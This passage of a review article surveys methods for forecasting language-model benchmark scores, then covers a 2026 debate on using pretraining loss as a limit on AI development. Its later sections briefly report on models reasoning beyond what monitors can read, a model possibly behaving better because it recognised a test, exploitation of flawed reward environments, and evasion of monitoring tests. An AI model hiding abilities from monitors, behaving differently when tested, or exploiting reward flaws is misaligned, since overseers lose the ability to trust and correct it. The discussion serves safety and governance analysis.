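They also offer two extensions. One replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. The other forecasts the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a programming problem succeeds, and its average error was 2.8 points.

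Unlike loss formulas, the direct law has no irreducible term, so it implies that accuracy approaches 100% with enough compute. Accuracy can't approach 100% on benchmarks with wrong or ambiguous answers, so Krajewski and colleagues suggest a version with a lower ceiling for them.

### Using public models instead of a new ladder

All of these methods require a series of training runs with the same recipe, which few researchers can afford. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use existing models instead. Models from different developers don't fall on a single curve when their performance is plotted against compute, because some developers get much more ability out of the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replace compute with a measure of general ability that they calculate from ordinary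 benchmark scores.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It uses principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second sum emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

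If $S_1, \dots, S_K$ are a model's values on these sums and $E$ is its error rate on some more complicated task, the law is

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} = \alpha + \beta_1 S_1 + \dots + \beta_K S_K$$

The left side converts an error rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, so error follows an S-shaped curve as ability changes. Within one model family, each $S$ rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs between families.

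Suppose that family X reaches an ability of 1 with $10^{23}$ operations, and the less efficient family Y needs $10^{24}$. A forecaster using only compute would expect the Y model to be better. Under the observational law, the two models have the same ability, so they should do equally well on the new task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the law on tasks where models act as agents, for example by using tools or browsing the web over many steps. They fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and report that it predicted GPT-4's performance precisely. They also fitted it to models weaker than Llama-2 7B and forecast several supposedly emergent abilities, which followed a smooth S-shaped curve once enough models filled the gaps. The same method predicted the gains stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning.

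The GPT-4 forecast had to start from GPT-4's own scores on the simpler benchmarks, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. The result therefore shows that we can predict an existing model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to extrapolate the relationship between compute and ability for that model's family, which again requires several models trained with the same recipe.

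Errors in the simpler scores also carry over into the forecast. If a developer has trained a model on text resembling the simpler benchmarks, as Huang and colleagues suspected of Alibaba's Qwen models, the law will overestimate that model's scores on complicated tasks. The models in the sample predate reasoning models, whose much heavier post-training may have changed how scores on simple and complicated tasks are related.

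### Ranking training data with very small models

A developer choosing between two corpora needs to predict which one will produce the better model, not exactly how well each will score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models identify the better corpus. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Every model had a budget of 100 tokens per parameter, but most of the repeat runs stopped early.

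The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. In each pair, the better corpus is the one whose billion-parameter models score higher on average across the three seeds. A method's decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it correctly predicts the better corpus, so random guessing gives 50% on average.

Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This ranking was right for about 80% of pairs of corpora, using models that each take about 2% as much compute as the target model. They also tried eight scaling-law methods, including two-step and single-step versions, which extrapolate a separate curve for each corpus. None gave better decisions for the same compute.

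This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. Either few such crossovers happen between the small models and the target, or fitting a curve adds as much error as it removes. The measured curves often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. More crossovers could occur if the target were much larger than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

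Magnusson and colleagues made equal or better decisions when they scored the small models by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, instead of by accuracy. Measures of this kind identified the winner in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The small models needed 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount used to train a model with 10 million parameters.

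The probability of the correct answer ignores the wrong options, though Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had found them crucial for predicting accuracy. In very small models, ignoring them seems to matter less than whether the model has learned anything about the subject from its corpus. Even the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct answer. As the small models approached the target's size, accuracy and other measures that take the wrong options into account became better predictors.

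How well a benchmark separates corpora depends on the typical difference between their scores and on the noise between runs. If two corpora truly differ by 1 point and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each will identify the better corpus only about 64% of the time. Using probabilities helped on many tasks because it either reduced the noise or widened the differences.

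Small models solve so few of the Python problems that ranking corpora by accuracy was close to chance, while ranking them by probability was right about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither measure predicted which corpus would produce the more accurate large model, although probability in small models predicted probability in large ones in over 80% of pairs. Qin and colleagues' results for hard tasks had the same limit.

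### Predicting the rest of a training run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a training run's early scores to forecast its later ones, with a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network receives the model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of validation text. It outputs a range of likely accuracies for any later point in the run.

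The network could learn from 9,504 accuracy curves from the DataDecide models, covering 66 tasks for each of 144 runs (six model sizes on 24 corpora). Because it learns what such curves tend to look like, it can represent a score that levels off or declines, whereas a logistic law (an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy) always moves in one direction.

In the tests, the network used the first 20% of each run to forecast the other 80%. The tests covered new seeds, a corpus missing from the network's training examples, and models of up to 12 billion parameters from other families. The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws. It also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training. In 76.6% of comparisons between two runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the higher score, compared with 63.7% for logistic laws.

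The logistic laws received the true later losses, which a forecaster wouldn't have, but not the run's early accuracies, which the network did receive. A version of the network that saw those accuracies but no losses achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the remaining 10%. A version that received the average validation probability instead did no better than the one without losses. This supports the idea that averaging discards useful information, but that information improved the forecasts by only about 0.15 points here.

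The network's uncertainty estimates were good. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. All 66 tasks involve choosing among given answers, so we don't know how well the network would forecast scores on tests where a model writes its own answers. A developer must also complete a fifth of the run before getting a forecast, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

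### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise good steps towards a solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed each model an expert's written solution and record its predictions at every token. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't generate any text.

They calculate ten quantities at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, or how spread out the model's probabilities were. They then average each quantity over the solution in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model was unsure. This produces 80 proxy measures.

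The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose a model's top guess matches the expert on 90 of 100 tokens, and the model had low confidence on the ten it missed. With equal weights, it scores 90%. If each of those ten tokens counts five times as much as the others, it scores $90/140$, or 64%.

Patel and colleagues first ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks, including GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME. Other language models wrote the expert solutions. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's ranking and the true ranking.

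| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy measure | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum of three measures | 0.78 |
| Trained ranker using all 80 | 0.81 |

The researchers chose or trained the proxies using the scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then tested them on the other two. Loss on web text was not selected or trained on any benchmark scores. Most of the models in the final ranking had also been used for the selection, so a trained ranker could partly learn which models are generally strong. The comparison of 0.54 with 0.36 is fairer, though even the single measure was the best of 80 on the benchmarks used to select it. Web-text loss is also an especially weak baseline here, because it does not capture most of what post-training adds to a reasoning model.

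In a second test, Patel and colleagues ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora. The best proxy was the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It picked the better corpus in over 85% of pairs, using about 0.001% of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy took around 10,000 times as much compute to match that result. The proxy was selected as the best of 80 measures, which probably makes its advantage look somewhat larger than it is.

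The third test used checkpoints up to step 80,000 of a single OLMo-3-7B run to forecast scores at the end of the run, at step 1.4 million. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with a proxy, 5.9 with web-text loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy had the lowest error on only five of the ten, but it avoided the errors of 9 to 13 points that the other two produced on several tasks.

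No single proxy did best in all three tests, so a developer has to choose one using whatever scores are available. Patel and colleagues haven't checked how sensitive the results are to that choice. They also tested score forecasts only on the easier benchmarks, not on the hard reasoning problems in the first test.

### Giving small models hints

On hard problems where a model has to write its own answer, small models score near zero because partial progress earns nothing. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the problems easier until small models can solve some of them. They control how much help a model gets with a hint level $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original benchmark, and they provide the help in three ways:

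- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden. At $H = 0.3$, a random 70% of the words are hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, or logit. This method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to the small model's own.

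The researchers found that accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and that a higher hint level has much the same effect as a larger model. They therefore fit one formula to both:

$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\; l + (u-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters). The S-shaped function $\sigma$ raises accuracy from a lower limit $l$ to an upper limit $u$, and $F$ is a floor for models too weak to show any progress. Adding one unit of hint has the same effect as adding $\beta_2/\beta_1$ units of $C$. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, one enters its compute and sets $H$ to zero.

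The table shows an invented example with $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 10$, $\beta_3 = -47$, no floor, and limits of 0% and 100%.

| Training compute | No hint | $H = 0.4$ | $H = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.002% | 0.1% | 5% |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| $10^{23}$ (forecast) | 27% | | |

Without hints, the three small models would get about one question right in total on a thousand-question test, too few to fit a curve. In their hinted scores, raising $H$ by 0.4 has about the same effect as increasing compute a hundredfold. This equivalence and the shape of the curve give the forecast of 27% for the large model.

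The main test used Delphi, a series of base models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave hints by logit mixing, using as the teacher an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the worked solution in its prompt. The hinted law, fitted to models with at most $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

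Across nine different sets of small models, the hinted law's forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6. These forecasts used the average of several runs at each compute level. With only one run per level, the average error rose to 10.2 points, so the law would have been much less useful to a developer who trained only one model at each level.

Truncation and masking need no teacher, but they help only models that can use the text they are given. Under truncation, Delphi models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% even with the whole solution in the prompt (reworded to leave out the final answer). Beyond about ten times the compute, masking alone forecast scores much too low and truncation alone forecast scores much too high. Averaging the two forecasts worked well, but the errors might not cancel in other model families.

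They also applied this average to finished models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Across these families and Delphi, the hinted forecast for the largest model was better than a standard one in 17 of 19 cases, and the median error was 4.3 points instead of 21. In its worst case, the standard law was fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models and predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The researchers chose families in which some models scored zero and others didn't, and a standard law is weakest on such families.

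Delphi is the only one of the five families that was built for studying scale, so the method has had only one clean test. The method requires correct worked solutions, which are hardest to get for problems that current models can't solve. Logit mixing also needs a teacher with the same tokenizer, and the forecasts were poor when van Adrichem and colleagues used a teacher from the same model family.

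### What each method needs

These studies tested different tasks and models and extrapolated over different ranges of compute, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their errors directly. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the target's compute to that of the runs or checkpoints behind the forecast. An average error of 2 points at a ratio below seven may be easier to achieve than an error of 3 points at a ratio of a thousand. Rank correlations and shares of correctly ordered pairs aren't comparable with these errors either, because a method can order every model correctly and still get all their scores wrong.

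| Method | What it needs | Where researchers tested it | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Small runs, plus older and stronger models | ARC Challenge, one 405-billion-parameter model | 3,800 times |
| Two steps, by Bhagia and colleagues | Small runs that vary in both size and tokens | Multiple-choice tasks, 7 and 13 billion parameters | About 100 times |
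| Direct law, by Krajewski and colleagues | Runs at least 5 points above chance | Twelve benchmarks, up to 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times |
| Observational law, by Ruan and colleagues | Simple benchmark scores for many public models and for the target | Agent tasks, supposedly emergent abilities, gains from written reasoning | Unknown for GPT-4 |
| Probability of correct answers, by Magnusson and colleagues | One small model per corpus | Ranking 25 corpora for billion-parameter models | Up to 10,000 times |
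| Neural network, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The first 20% of the run, and many past runs | 66 classification tasks, up to 12 billion parameters | 5 times |
| Expert solutions, by Patel and colleagues | Written solutions, and some benchmark scores for choosing a proxy | Ranking 18 reasoning models and 25 corpora, and one 7-billion-parameter run | 18 times for scores, about 100,000 for ranking corpora |
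| Hints, by van Adrichem and colleagues | Worked solutions, sometimes a teacher model, and preferably several seeds | GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, five model families | 1,000 times in the main test |

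## Can a loss threshold serve as a limit on AI development?

Loss can serve as an early warning for a company tracking its own models, but it would work poorly as the only limit on several companies at once. Their losses aren't on a common scale, a developer can report a higher loss without building a weaker model, and a limit on pretraining loss doesn't restrict post-training. The question became practical in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed shared limits based partly on loss and Anthropic's chief science officer replied.

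### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses and argued that rival developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

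*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify a threshold or milestone and leaves open who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the proposal, but OpenAI hasn't announced it as company policy.

Pachocki's earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) helps explain why he would tie monitoring to pretraining. He writes that OpenAI supervises reasoning models mainly by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But the method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. If so, a lower loss means more ability that monitors can't see, whereas some of the ability added by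 reinforcement learning appears in text they can read.

机器之心 lists other advantages that Pachocki sees in loss. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

A loss limit would also account for better algorithms, which a compute limit misses, because they lower the loss even when compute stays the same. Current laws use compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models partly by a training threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so fast that a developer could stay at the frontier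 without ever exceeding the threshold in a single run.

### OpenAI's losses and the break in 2026

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table combines figures from 机器之心 with those in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Raschka explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so each perplexity in the third column is *e* raised to the loss.

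| Model | Loss, in nats | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful written reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | Major mathematical results, from about 0.76 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities" |

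Pachocki also says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8, a perplexity of 2.23. The whole range looks narrow, since GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of 37% and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. Nothing special happens at a perplexity of exactly 2 (a loss of 0.693), although it falls inside the window where Pachocki expects the next abilities. Measuring the same models on a different set of code would also give different values.

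Two days later, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's series. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 14% a year after it. METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

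At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about two and a half to four months, compared with about a year and a half to two and a half years at the old rate. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, so this isn't a reliable forecast, but a limit near 0.70 could start to restrict development very soon.

### Is the break real?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text.

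A small test set is unlikely to have produced the break. Suppose the set has only 100,000 tokens and per-token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats. The standard error is then 0.006 nats, or 0.02 if every ten tokens count as one independent token. Both are well below the fall in METR's fitted line between February and November 2026, which is about 0.12 nats. The models were also all tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all their losses in the same direction.

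OpenAI also switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer split the code into 3% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 3%, from 0.91 to 0.94, even if the model predicted the code equally well. Without a correction, the switch could have hidden progress between the two models and made the early part of the curve look too flat. It couldn't explain the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

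Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers now emphasise more in training. Ivanov's similar results with code and web text weaken this objection, but they describe an average trend in other developers' models, not the sudden change at OpenAI. OpenAI could settle this by measuring all 13 models on several kinds of text, in bits per byte. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

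The most puzzling evidence is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how much the finished model gains from writing more tokens before it answers. Models can write at length on both indices, so progress in either raises the scores. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, ability could have risen steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell steeply.

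This fits OpenAI's reasoning models, which scored far higher at almost the same loss. METR presents it only as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, the break is real, but a 0.1-nat fall in loss added much less capability in 2026 than the scores and losses of earlier models would have suggested.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses, including those of three unreleased models. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 reports, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index where available.

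| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
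| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the latest unreleased model. That change is far smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold one, so Anthropic's curve is weak evidence for a sudden acceleration across the industry.

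The table better supports using loss to follow one company's progress. It has seven models from June 2026 onwards, and in 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scored higher than the unreleased August model despite a higher loss. Loss and post-training both improved over those months, which partly explains the agreement.

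Among Anthropic's models, a larger drop in loss did not always come with a larger gain in score. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006, three times as much, but the score rose by only 2.0 points. Anthropic could have used its loss curve to expect that Fable 5.2 would be stronger than Opus 5.5, but not to predict by how much.

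### What a limit on pretraining would miss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that a loss limit doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. This is a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki also mentions other measurements in his proposal, and a limit that only partly slows progress could still be worth having. Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, and halving it would be a large effect.

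Kaplan expects that if a limit kept developers from lowering the loss any further, they would put smaller, cheaper base models through far more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. The limit would then depend on where a developer drew the line between the two stages.

Kaplan thinks this shift would make models more dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains models in environments, each with tasks and a rule for rewarding success, and Anthropic runs thousands of them. If a rule is flawed, intensive training can strengthen whatever behaviour exploits it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

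Kaplan compared four models that entered post-training in the same batch as evidence that stronger pretraining can help with alignment. An automated audit scored how often the models behaved in misaligned ways, so lower scores were better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

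Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison suggests that a better base model ends up better aligned after similar post-training, but it doesn't test the other half of the argument, that a weaker base model with much more reinforcement learning ends up worse aligned.

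Pachocki's concern about monitoring supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan accepts that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He replies that the monitoring models also improve with pretraining. That helps only if they improve at least as fast as the models they monitor, and neither company has published evidence that they do. The dispute is therefore about whether ability that leaves no written trace is harder to manage than behaviour that a faulty reward has strengthened.

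A pause in pretraining wouldn't stop research on pretraining either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Anthropic's point that developers could use the time to find better training methods. Pachocki himself thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If developers saved up such advances during a pause, the first model after it could be a much larger step than the ones the limit had prevented.

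### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Under Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, people usually find ways to improve the number without improving the thing it stands for. With a loss limit, developers would instead gain by making their models appear less capable.

Kaplan argues that some training choices can raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives several of Kaplan's examples. Developers could change the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining and let later training make up the difference. They could train on additional objectives, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. They could also let the format of their training text drift from that of the test text.

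In Han and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay slightly raised the loss of over-trained models but improved their performance after fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have a good reason to use it that is unrelated to any loss limit, which would make deliberate evasion very hard to prove. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

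An outside evaluator with access to the base model could undo some of these tricks by training the model briefly on text similar to the test data and then measuring the loss again. This would remove much of the effect of an unfamiliar format or poorly calibrated confidence. It wouldn't work for a text diffusion model, which has no ordinary next-token loss.

Kaplan argues that scores on an index of finished models are harder to fake than pretraining loss, because customers pay for what the finished models can do. A developer that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. The argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, because the company can report scores for a poor version and use a good one.

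### One threshold for several companies

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but these figures don't show which model predicts text better, because the two companies used different test data. Any differences in tokenizers would also affect the numbers. If both companies had the same limit of 0.70, OpenAI would be close to it, and Anthropic would have passed it with its first model in 2023.

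Matching models with similar capability scores does not give a consistent conversion between the two companies' loss scales. GPT-4o scored 127 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, which would make a loss of 0.904 for OpenAI equivalent to 0.279 for Anthropic. But o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 149, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 140.5 at 0.279. Matching by o3 would therefore make OpenAI's 0.90 equivalent to a lower Anthropic loss. The conversion depends on post-training, which the loss was supposed to leave out. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one.

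A better solution is to test every company's models on the same text and report bits per byte, which would deal with most of the tokenizer problem. The choice of text would still affect the results. OpenAI's code probably resembles OpenAI's training data more than it resembles Anthropic's, and experiments with smaller models have shown that changing the test text can reverse which training corpus looks better. The text would have to be new, varied and secret, because a developer that had it could train on it or avoid training on similar text. An outside evaluator would therefore need to run the test.

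As a more modest first step, Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its losses. He thinks it is fine if the numbers aren't comparable at first, because how loss changes within one family of models matters most. Each company could then set limits on its own loss scale, which is close to what Kaplan understands Pachocki to mean by developers using the measure individually. But nobody could tell whether two companies' limits were equally strict, and a company that suspected its rival had an easier limit would have less reason to keep its own.

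### Choosing a number without knowing what lies beyond it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded to OpenAI's chart by noting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's labels for losses of 0.91, 0.8 and 0.76 describe what OpenAI found after reaching those levels. He forecasts that important abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not specify which ones.

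This makes it very hard to place a limit just before a particular danger. Earlier loss levels are of little help, because an ability can depend on a rare skill that hardly affects the average loss, and two runs with equal loss may not both learn it. But a limit can be useful even if nobody can predict which ability will appear next. If every fall of about 0.1 nats has brought surprises, a developer has a reason to stop and test at smaller intervals than that. Yudkowsky's observation supports frequent checks, and is evidence against treating 0.70 as a known boundary between safe and dangerous models.

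Precision is also a problem. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 runs, loss varied by 0.02 nats between random seeds, which is as wide as Pachocki's whole window from 0.68 to 0.70. The variation may well be smaller in today's models and on OpenAI's code. If it isn't, luck could decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. At OpenAI's recent pace, an improvement of 0.02 nats takes almost seven weeks.

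### Measures to use alongside loss

Anthropic's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds other measurements. According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes tracking:

- the general ability of models after post-training, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index
- their ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for this purpose
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

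The last two are closer to what both companies say they fear, AI improving itself without human oversight. They are also harder to measure, because a model that can evade monitoring might hide the ability during a test, and a company's research can speed up for many reasons besides AI. Loss has the advantage of being available before post-training has produced a model that can act on its own.

Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to check the measurements. These are outsiders with access similar to that of employees, and both companies have agreed to host them. They could test unreleased models, which matter most for a limit. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points above its best released one, so a rule that applied only at release would take effect after the company had begun using the stronger model for research.

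Kaplan would combine this with a waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would spend some days evaluating it before using it to develop more capable AI. Amodei has also announced that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A waiting period requires a rule for deciding which new models are strong enough to trigger it, but not a common scale or a forecast of what appears at a loss of 0.70. A company could base the rule on its own loss curve and apply it as soon as pretraining ends.
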